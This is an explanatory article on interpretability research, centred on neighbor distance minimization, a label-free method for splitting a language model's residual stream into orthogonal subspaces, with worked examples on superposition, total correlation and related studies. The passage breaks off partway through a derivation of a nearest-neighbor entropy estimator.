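# Splitting a language model's residual stream into orthogonal subspaces without labels

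## What it means to split the residual stream into orthogonal subspaces

A transformer language model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. The vector carries many facts at once, such as which token this is, which token came before it and what the text is about. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, want to separate these facts. One approach is to look for a fixed set of subspaces, all at right angles to one another, that together fill the whole space and each hold one kind of fact.

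In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025, published at ICLR 2026) proposed neighbor distance minimization (NDM), a method that learns such a split from the vectors alone. In GPT-2 Small, they examined the vector at one occurrence of the token "a" in four of the subspaces they had found. They read the current token from one subspace, the preceding word ("under") from another, the position in the text (around 118) from a third, and the topic (licences and permission) from the fourth. They tried only two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, both small by current standards, so the evidence for the approach is still thin.

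### The residual stream and its coordinates

A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer applies a linear map to the vector, computes an output from the result, and adds that output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer, often works with only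 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token position. To study many activations together, researchers collect them from the same place in the model, called an activation site. Huang and Hahn count layers from zero and distinguish two sites in each layer, "mid" after attention adds its output and "post" after the MLP adds its output. The vector for "a" came from layer 4, post. A split learned at one site applies to every token position at that site.

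The individual coordinates of the vector need not mean anything on their own, because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps. Rotating the whole stream and building the opposite rotation into those maps gives a model with the same behavior but entirely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, after changing its normalization step to work the same way under any rotation. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

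"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" reports that coordinates in trained models do not look arbitrary. In a model of 200 million parameters, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. In a randomly chosen set of axes, large features should spread over many coordinates instead. The paper tentatively attributes this pattern to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well without the extreme values in the residual stream, which suggests that the model does not need the special coordinates.

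Neurons differ somewhat from residual-stream coordinates. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the computation depends on the choice of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

### Rotating, cutting and restoring an activation

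A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. It forms a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to that vector. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix whose rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by it rotates the space, sometimes with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Multiplying by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, undoes this exactly.

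Huang and Hahn define a partition as an orthogonal matrix R and a dimension configuration, which gives the number of subspaces and the dimension of each. R rotates the space, and the configuration then divides the rotated coordinates into consecutive blocks, one for each subspace.

Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Let R have the rows

- (2/3, −2/3, 1/3)
- (2/3, 1/3, −2/3)
- (1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

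and let the configuration be [2, 1], a plane and a line. Take the activation h = (5, 2, 0). Each coordinate of Rh is the dot product of h with one row, which gives Rh = (2, 4, 3). The cut leaves (2, 4) as the block for the plane and (3) as the block for the line.

Setting one block to zero and multiplying by the transpose gives the other block's contribution in the original coordinates. The plane's block, padded to (2, 4, 0), becomes (4, 0, −2). The line's block, padded to (0, 0, 3), becomes (1, 2, 2). These are the projections of h onto the two subspaces. Their dot product is 4 + 0 − 4 = 0, so they are at right angles, and their sum is (5, 2, 0), the original activation. The split loses no information, and the same holds in 1,536 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the blocks in Huang and Hahn's partition range from 64 to 256 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates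 each activation, using a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

The subspaces depend on the configuration as well as the matrix. With the same R and the configuration [1, 2], the blocks would be (2) and (4, 3), and the subspaces would be different. However, many matrices describe the same partition. If we rotate the first two rows of R within the plane they span, the numbers in the plane's block change but the plane does not. The individual axes inside a block therefore have no special meaning, and the results of a method of this kind apply only to whole blocks.

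### Subspaces are not regions

An orthogonal partition divides directions among subspaces, and every activation has a component in every subspace, as (5, 2, 0) had one in the plane and one on the line. This differs from the usual sense of "partition", in which each member of a set goes into exactly one bin.

Other work does sort activations into groups. Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, divide the space into a great many flat-sided cells, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes interpreting those cells. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model in which activations form thousands of Gaussian clouds, each with its own center and its own ten directions of local variation. This gives each activation a most probable cloud and an offset from that cloud's center.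 In Llama-3.1-8B, one cloud centers on the token "National", and another covers several film genres.

Whether subspaces or regions give a more compact description depends on how the model stores information. If an activation records three independent facts, each with ten possible values, three subspaces with ten typical positions each cover every case, whereas it could take up to a thousand regions to give each combination its own. But if the same direction marks genre in text about films and something unrelated in text about law, regions with their own local directions can represent this difference, while a single global split can't.

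### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. It could be the grammatical number of a noun or a mention of a particular person. In the simplest account, each feature has one direction in the space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give and uses several provisional ones.

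A space can hold only as many mutually orthogonal feature directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a model stores more features than that by using directions that are not orthogonal. For example, five features spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart. Activating one at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbors. A later layer can remove an error this small by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. When several features are active together, the errors add up and this method can fail. Splitting the space into orthogonal subspaces still allows superposition within each subspace. A five-dimensional subspace can hold ten features, for instance, as long as their directions all lie within it.

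### Measuring how far subspaces depend on each other

Two orthogonal subspaces can still contain related information. Information theory describes such relationships using entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely tokens has 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the sum of the two variables' entropies minus the entropy of the pair. Suppose one block records whether the current token is "Paris" or "Rome", with equal odds, and another whether the country under discussion is France or Italy. If the city always determines the country, each block has 1 bit of entropy and so does the pair, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second block instead recorded an unrelated variable with two equally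 likely values, the pair would have 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information would be zero.

Total correlation extends this to any number of variables X₁ to X_S:

C(X₁, …, X_S) = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

Here H is entropy, and the last term is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about all the variables together. C is zero only if all the variables are independent, so it can detect dependence that is absent from every pair. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. But any two determine the third, so the individual entropies sum to 3 bits while the joint entropy is 2 bits, and the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

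Total correlation depends on the choice of rotation. For example, activations in a plane might record two independent coin tosses, one along each axis, giving four equally likely points: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each coordinate has 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 2, so the total correlation is zero. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees puts the points on the axes, about 1.41 from the origin. Each coordinate is then zero half of the time, positive a quarter of the time and negative a quarter of the time, which gives it 1.5 bits. The pair still has 2 bits because there are still four equally likely points, so the total correlation rises to 1 bit. The linear correlation is zero both before and after the rotation, so a method that uses only linear correlation, such as principal component analysis, could not tell which axes separate the two tosses.

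Real activations vary continuously, and the entropy of a continuous variable changes when a map stretches or squeezes the space. An orthogonal matrix R does not stretch or squeeze the space, so it leaves the joint entropy unchanged and affects only the sum of the subspaces' separate entropies. The rotation that minimizes this sum therefore also minimizes the total correlation. Huang and Hahn offer this as a heuristic interpretation of their training objective, which they describe as a search for subspaces that are as independent as possible.

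### What "without labels" excludes

Learned rotations of this kind predate NDM. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a human hypothesis about what the network does. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, which is like a program with named variables, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. DAS then takes two inputs, rotates the activations from both, replaces one variable's block in the first activation with the block from the second, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. If the block holds that variable, the network's output should match the answer the causal model gives for the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the two match as often as possible, while the network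 stays frozen.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose we try to make the first input true by replacing the first neuron's value with the one it has for (1, 1), which is 0.60. The sum is then only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate from (1, 1) and rotate again, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network correctly answers "true".

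In a larger test, on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind (both equal or both unequal), the best learned rotation agreed with the causal model 100% of the time, against 60% for an exhaustive search over groups of neurons. In a language experiment on the model BERT, DAS found a subspace that fitted the variable "one word entails the other" perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held only the identities of the two words, so a variable that a researcher names in advance can pass the test and still not be what the subspace stores.

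*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need to set the block sizes by hand, but its method still requires a causal model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies such methods as "what-then-where", meaning that researchers first hypothesize an algorithm and then look for it in the activations.

A method without labels needs no causal model, no input pairs built around that model's variables, and no target answers. It takes activations from ordinary text and returns a partition into unnamed subspaces, and a person must then work out what, if anything, each one encodes. Human knowledge can still guide the choice among partitions, even when it plays no part in learning them. For example, the GPT-2 Small partition that Huang and Hahn interpret is the one whose training settings scored best on tests built from already known mechanisms in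 that model.

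## Why a network might give separate subspaces to separate variables

A transformer's design doesn't reserve parts of the residual stream for particular kinds of information, so if an orthogonal partition exists, training must have produced it. Huang and Hahn argue that training likely does this because of which features occur together. Features that often occur together interfere if they share dimensions, so training should push them towards right angles, while features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference. Many features also seem to come in groups in which at most one is active at a time. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "a" but not both, and the subject of a sentence can be Alice or Bob. If the groups are independent of each other, each should end up in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with its features in superposition inside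 it.

### Features that never occur together

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It stores five features in three dimensions:

- rock: (1/2, √3/2, 0)
- paper: (1/2, −√3/2, 0)
- scissors: (−1, 0, 0)
- heads: (0, 0, 1)
- tails: (0, 0, −1)

The directions for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane. Those for heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to that plane. If scissors and heads are active, the activation is (−1, 0, 1). To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and replace negative results with zero. Rock and paper give −1/2 and tails gives −1, so all three become zero, while scissors and heads each give 1. The readout is exactly right for this and every other combination of one hand sign and one side of the coin.

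The scheme fails when two features from the same set are active. Heads and tails cancel completely, and rock and paper are each read at half strength. The result can be worse in the previous section's pentagon of features. If the two neighbors of an absent feature are active, each neighbor has a reading of 0.19, while the absent feature has a reading of 0.62. Subtracting 0.31 to remove interference then leaves only the absent feature above zero. Huang and Hahn use a five-feature example of this kind to argue that co-occurring features need more nearly orthogonal directions.

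### Sparsity and mutual exclusiveness

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues explained superposition by sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. They trained a small network to compress a list of feature values x and then restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, h is the compressed activation, and b adds a constant to each reading. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. In the basic experiments, each feature was independently zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

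The loss shows why sparsity matters. For inputs with exactly one active feature, at strength 1, and with all features equally important, it is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum penalizes features that the network fails to restore. The second penalizes interference, which is a false reading of feature j when only feature i is active. Two directions with a negative dot product cause no penalty if b is zero, because ReLU removes the negative reading. Inputs with several active features add errors, but these inputs become rare as sparsity increases.

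Huang and Hahn suggest that mutual exclusiveness could be a more fundamental condition than sparsity. Suppose each of 20 features is active on 3.75% of inputs. If they are independent, two or more are active on about 17% of inputs. If at most one can be active at a time, this never happens, although each feature is just as sparse.

Elhage and colleagues had already tested much of this idea. Like Huang and Hahn later, they built "anticorrelated" sets in which either all features are inactive or one randomly chosen feature is active. With two such pairs in two dimensions, training placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also built correlated sets, whose features are always active together, and training placed those features at right angles when there was room. When three correlated pairs had to share two dimensions, there was too little room, and the members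 of each pair ended up side by side.

They also found orthogonal blocks in networks whose features were all independent and equally common. In one typical arrangement, three features formed a triangle in a plane and two others pointed in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it, much like the game example. The features were interchangeable, so it made no difference which of them shared a block. Orthogonal blocks alone are therefore weak evidence that a network has separate variables.

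### Feature groups in a toy network

Huang and Hahn trained the same toy network on larger groups. In the first run, 40 features in two groups of 20 shared 12 dimensions. Each group had no active feature 25% of the time and otherwise had one, with a random strength. After training, the dot products between features of different groups were zero, while features within a group overlapped. Each group occupied five dimensions, leaving two unused. The fraction of variance unexplained (the reconstruction error divided by the total variance of x) was 0.059.

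They then varied the groups, the dimensions and how often the groups were silent:

| Group sizes | Dimensions | Each group silent | Variance unexplained | Learned geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 0.059 | Groups at right angles |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0% | 0.028 | Strong separation |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 50% | 0.028 | Strong separation |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 0.035 | Some overlap between groups |
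| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 0.166 | The two groups of 15 share dimensions |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 0.066 | Strong separation |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | 0.016 | Right angles within groups as well |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 25% | 0.025 | Strong separation |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 0.033 | Strong separation |

The exceptions fit the argument. When each of two groups is silent 25% of the time, both are active on 56% of inputs, but when each is silent 75% of the time, this falls to about 6%. Features in different groups are then almost mutually exclusive too, so there is less reason to separate them. The 10-dimensional run had no room for four orthogonal subspaces, and the groups with the rarer features merged. Each of those features was active on 5% of inputs, compared with 15% for a feature in a group of five. Small differences in error between rows probably mean little, since the first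 run did worse than both the runs with more silence and those with less.

NDM later recovered the groups, exactly or nearly, from h alone in the four toy networks for which Huang and Hahn report its results. But they put the groups into the data by hand and made them independent of each other, so the runs support the step from groups to subspaces but can't show that a language model's features come in such groups. Huang and Hahn think exclusiveness is pervasive in language. This is clearly right for token identities but less clear for topics, since a text can be about law and medicine at once.

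Exclusive features also need not be values of one variable. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which rarely appear in the same text, so a network could store both in the same dimensions just to save space. They contrast this with the days of the week, which might share a subspace because their cyclic order is useful to the network.

### When interference helps

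The premise that co-occurring features interfere harmfully also has exceptions. Suppose two features always have the same value, and we give both the same direction, with length 1/√2. Half of each feature's reading then comes from the feature itself and half from its partner, so one dimension restores both exactly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference and shows that it extends to larger sets of correlated features whose variation fits into a few dimensions.

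The same kind of network was trained on 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, it placed the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and used ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

They then used real text, with 10,000 features that each recorded whether a certain word appeared in a passage. In 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Using ReLU to remove interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the sum grows with the number of features. Under constructive interference, it grows only with the number of dimensions, so the penalty is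 much smaller.

These networks are as simplified as Huang and Hahn's, but their data has more realistic correlations. The results suggest that co-occurring features move apart when there is enough room and move together when space is tight or weight decay is strong. If they move together, a subspace might contain words that appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", instead of the alternative values of one variable.

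### Irreducible features

Huang and Hahn connect their feature groups to earlier work on features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

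- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, one of them lower-dimensional. In the simplest case, a and b are never active together.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible. Latitude and longitude, for example, meet the first condition. The days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, are close to irreducible. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues tested the first condition by finding the rotation with the least mutual information between the axes, and the second by measuring how many points fit inside a narrow band around a line.

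Huang and Hahn say that each feature group can be thought of as one irreducible feature, but this doesn't fit the definition of irreducible. Engels and colleagues give dog breed, encoded with one direction per breed, as an example of a mixture, which is reducible. Yet dog breed is also a typical feature group, since a dog normally has only one breed. In both ideas, the parts of a unit depend on each other, and separate units are independent.

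They also make different predictions about geometry. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of irreducible features, most of them inactive at any time, and that there are many more features than dimensions. The subspaces of these features are only nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from any two of them is at most some small δ. An exact partition of d dimensions has at most d subspaces, and fewer if any of them has more than one dimension. If Engels and colleagues are right, a typical subspace in a partition would have to hold many irreducible features.

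### Factored representations in small transformers

More direct evidence for orthogonal subspaces comes from transformers trained on artificial sequences. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden random processes. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. The five symbols were combined into a single token, giving 432 possible tokens. The transformer saw only these tokens, not the processes that produced them.

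To predict the next token well, the network had to keep track of what the past tokens revealed about each process. This takes two numbers per process, or 10 in total. Representing all combinations of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. When the processes are independent, the 10 numbers determine the 242, so tracking each process separately loses no information. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance of the activations, compared with a predicted 135 if the network represented all combinations. The residual stream had 120 dimensions in the main experiments. Results were similar with 480, which is enough for either representation.

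Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately, while the combined data needed 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. This count does not measure the angles between subspaces, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. They therefore measured the overlap between subspaces directly. It fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, though only in the two leading dimensions of each subspace. They describe the orthogonality as approximate.

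Another experiment replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the best estimates for the five processes become dependent on each other, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still began with about ten dimensions at every noise level and used more only later in training. With 20% noise, they stayed close to ten. This suggests that training favors separate representations even when they make predictions somewhat worse.

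This evidence supports Huang and Hahn's conclusion through a different argument. The estimates vary continuously and are not sets of exclusive features, and separation helps because it needs fewer dimensions.

A network can use separate subspaces even when the processes aren't independent. Shai and colleagues also found separate representations when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. The transformers in their study represented the estimate for each agent in a separate subspace. Replacing the estimate for one agent with one from another sequence closed about 98% of the gap to the correct new prediction, although this did not work for every process they tried.

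The result depended on whether the tokens contained enough information to track each agent separately. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the estimates became entangled, and the average number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance rose from 16 to 27. Both papers used small transformers and data with a known structure, so we don't yet know whether language models trained on ordinary text do the same.

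### Cities, countries and continents

Some variables in language depend strongly on each other. Suppose a model represents a city, its country and its continent. Each variable forms a feature group, since a place can't be in both France and Japan, for example. But the city determines the country, and the country usually determines the continent.

Huang and Hahn's argument leads to conflicting predictions for cities and countries. Paris and France occur together, so their directions should be at right angles. Paris and Japan rarely occur together, so their directions could share dimensions, and the subspace for cities would then overlap with the one for countries. Separate directions for countries might also be unnecessary. If the directions for Paris, Lyon and Marseille have a common component, that component can represent France.

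Measurements of related concepts look more like this second arrangement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the vectors for general concepts such as "mammal" with those for specific ones such as "dog". The two vectors are far from orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.72 (roughly 44 degrees), but the difference between them is almost exactly orthogonal to the general vector at every layer. If places work the same way, an orthogonal partition could separate the continent from what distinguishes a country within it. The subspaces would still be dependent, because what distinguishes France from other European countries also identifies the continent.

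These right angles may come mostly from how often words appear near each other, rather than from avoiding interference. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar geometry from these co-occurrence statistics. In word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word, the leading directions of variation separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories. The same pattern appears in language models. On this account, word statistics produce approximate orthogonality, and concept directions need not be exactly orthogonal.

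Evidence about named places and people is more limited. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work by Park and colleagues covered only single-token concepts in the unembedding, the last map from the residual stream to token scores. The paper extends that work to intermediate layers and to names such as "Babe Ruth".

### Why independence does not imply orthogonality

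A network can store even fully independent variables along directions that are not at right angles. Independence describes how often combinations of values occur, and it doesn't determine which directions the network uses to store them. For example, let a and b be independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and let the activation be h = au + bv, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The angle between u and v is about 53 degrees, but a later layer can still recover a exactly from the dot product of h with (1, −0.75), and b from the dot product with (0, 1.25).

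This is possible because the later layer can read along different directions from those used for writing. The toy network can't do this because it writes with W and reads with Wᵀ, so it penalizes overlap between independent groups more than a transformer does. If the reading weights were separate, we could stretch or skew h in any reversible way and undo the change when reading, without affecting the reconstruction error. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings.

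There are still reasons to expect nearly right angles. In the example, both reading vectors have length 1.25, so they amplify noise more than orthogonal vectors of length 1 would, and weight decay penalizes the extra length. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal in models such as LLaMA-2, although the training objective does not fix the angles. It attributes this to a tendency for a concept's vectors at the model's input and output to align, which makes the model more like the toy network.

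Separation might depend on which combinations of values occur, rather than on whether the variables are independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows mathematically that, in networks with a penalty on activity, variables get separate neurons if all combinations of their extreme values occur, however rare some of these are. By this criterion, a text's language and topic could be separate even if most texts about cricket are in English, whereas city and country could fail it because Paris never occurs with Japan. The theory concerns individual neurons, so applying it to subspaces of the residual stream is speculative.

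A method such as NDM searches only for orthogonal subspaces, so the subspaces it finds are at right angles whatever the network does. In signal processing, too, independent sources often mix along directions that are not orthogonal. In the coin example, an axis at right angles to v records only a, but the other axis then records 0.6a + b, which reveals both tosses. The total correlation is 1 bit, the minimum over all rotations. So even when the variables are independent, the subspaces of the best orthogonal partition can be dependent because of the angles at which the network stores the variables.

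## Finding the rotation by minimizing neighbor distances

NDM receives only activations, so its objective must be computable from them and improve as the split gets closer to the correct one. Within each subspace, NDM measures the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor, and it adjusts R to shorten these distances. NDM also merges subspaces during training, but how it learns R is easiest to follow with the dimension configuration fixed.

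### Right and wrong splits in three dimensions

Huang and Hahn illustrate the idea in three dimensions, with a group of three features in the xy plane and a group of two along the z axis. In the game example, rock, paper and scissors lie in the plane, and heads and tails lie along the axis. Suppose one hand sign and one side of the coin are active at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1.

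With the correct split, (xy, z), every activation's component in the xy plane lies on one of three rays from the origin, because only one hand sign is active at a time. Since the points all fall on these rays, each has a near neighbor. The wrong split, (xz, y), puts part of the hand sign and all of the coin into the same plane. Their strengths vary independently, so the points scatter across an area and their nearest neighbors are farther away.

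For 10,000 activations with uniformly distributed strengths, the average distance to the nearest neighbor under the correct split is about 0.00015 in the xy plane and 0.0001 on the z axis. Under the wrong split, it is about 0.008 in the xz plane and still about 0.0001 on the y axis, so the total is more than 30 times as large. The gap widens with more data, because 100 times as many activations make the distances 100 times shorter for points on a line but only 10 times shorter for points spread over a plane.

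Something similar happens if features are either on or off. Suppose an activation records two independent facts, each with 1,000 equally likely values. A pool of 10,000 other activations contains about ten exact matches for either fact alone, but has only about a 1% chance of containing a match for both. A subspace that holds one fact therefore gives distances near zero, while a subspace that mixes the two usually doesn't. This difference disappears if the pool contains every combination. The game has only six possible activations at full strength, so every activation would have a duplicate in a large pool, and the distances would be zero for any R.

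### The objective

For N activations h₁ to h_N, let ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ be the block of Rhₙ that belongs to subspace s. NDM minimizes

L(R) = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾), subject to RᵀR = I

Here n* is the activation nearest to n in subspace s, excluding n itself, so it can differ between subspaces. In a subspace for the current token, the nearest neighbor of an "a" might be another "a" from an unrelated text, and in a subspace for position it might be a different word at the same position.

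The constraint RᵀR = I keeps R orthogonal. Without it, multiplying R by 0.001 would make every distance a thousand times shorter without separating anything. Huang and Hahn enforce the constraint with a parametrization of the kind that libraries such as PyTorch provide. One common choice is to write R as the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, which is always orthogonal. A contains one free number in two dimensions, the rotation angle, and 294,528 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. Gradient descent can change these numbers freely, and R stays orthogonal.

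### One training step

R starts as the identity matrix, so the first subspaces are blocks of the model's own coordinates. Each step of the language-model version then works as follows:

1. Take 128 activations from a buffer and remove them from it.
2. Multiply them by the current R and cut the results into blocks.
3. Rotate and cut a large pool of other activations in the same way, and record the nearest one to each of the 128 in every subspace.
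4. Rotate the recorded neighbors again, now keeping track of how the distances depend on R, and average the distances over the batch and the subspaces.
5. Use the gradient of this average to update R with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0003.

The search in step 3 uses no gradients. A small enough rotation doesn't change which activation is nearest, unless two candidates are equally close, so the distance to the current neighbor gives the right gradient at that point. But an actual update can be large enough to make another candidate the nearest, which the gradient doesn't account for. In *ICA based on a Smooth Estimation of the Differential Entropy*, Faivishevsky and Goldberger replaced nearest-neighbor estimates with an average over neighbors of every rank because they considered the estimates too uneven and their gradients too hard to compute. Huang and Hahn keep the single nearest neighbor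 and say that this "atypical optimization problem" needs more study.

They call the size of the pool the search number. For GPT-2 Small, they tried 16,384, 81,920 and 409,600. Larger pools generally led to better partitions by their tests, but a larger pool allows fewer steps with a fixed compute budget. At the largest setting, one step compares about 52 million pairs of activations in each of GPT-2 Small's 24 initial subspaces, or about 1.3 billion pairs in total. R changes at every step, so NDM has to rotate the pool again each time.

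The cost is still modest. Huang and Hahn give these figures for a search number of 409,600 on H100s, which are data-center graphics processors:

| Model | Activation sites | Steps | H100-hours per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Layers 4, 6, 8 and 9, post | About 80,000 | About 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Layer 11, mid | About 80,000 | About 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 9, mid | About 50,000 | About 8 |

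Huang and Hahn capped training at 100,000 steps for GPT-2 Small and 150,000 for the larger models. Each site needs its own matrix, so covering both sites in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B would take about 450 H100-hours. Choosing the settings takes additional compute. For GPT-2 Small, they compared 24 combinations of settings at four sites, which meant training 96 matrices.

### Choosing the distance

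Huang and Hahn use ordinary Euclidean distance, and squaring it did not help in the toy networks. Squared distance should work less well because, for any fixed pair of activations, the squared distances in the subspaces add up to the squared distance in the whole space, which no rotation can change. A rotation can therefore reduce the total squared distance to nearest neighbors only because different subspaces have different nearest neighbors.

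Rotation can reduce the sum of unsquared distances even for a fixed pair of activations. Suppose two activations in a plane differ by (3, 4), and each subspace is a line. The two distances sum to 3 + 4 = 7. If we rotate the plane so that the whole difference lies along one axis, they sum to 5 + 0 = 5. The loss is therefore lower when two activations differ strongly in a few subspaces and hardly at all in the others. We would expect this pattern if each subspace held a separate variable, since two tokens might have the same position but different topics.

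This effect might explain why a search number of only 4 was crucial in Huang and Hahn's toy experiments, which they could not explain. With so few candidates, the nearest neighbor is often not very near, so the loss depends mostly on how differences between more or less arbitrary activations spread across the subspaces. But nobody has tested this explanation, and larger candidate pools did better in GPT-2 Small.

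Huang and Hahn also tried 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance, which compares directions and ignores lengths. It did worse than Euclidean distance in the toy networks and similarly or worse in GPT-2 Small. With this distance, they had to weight each subspace's loss by its dimension, which they did not do with Euclidean distance. In preliminary experiments without the weights, training mainly increased the similarity in small subspaces and somewhat neglected the large ones.

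### The link to total correlation

The three-dimensional picture assumes that features come in exclusive groups. Huang and Hahn give a second justification that doesn't need this assumption. Nearest-neighbor distances reflect entropy, so shortening them should lower the subspaces' entropies and therefore the total correlation.

The link comes from a method of estimating entropy published by Kozachenko and Leonenko in 1987. The entropy of a continuous variable is the average of −log μ(x), where μ is its probability density, so it is enough to estimate the log density at each sample. The distance to the nearest neighbor provides this estimate, because neighbors are close where the density is high. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, derive it in three steps:

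1. Let ε be twice the distance from a point x to its nearest neighbor among N samples. The ball around x that reaches this neighbor has volume c_d εᵈ, where d is the dimension and c_d is a constant.
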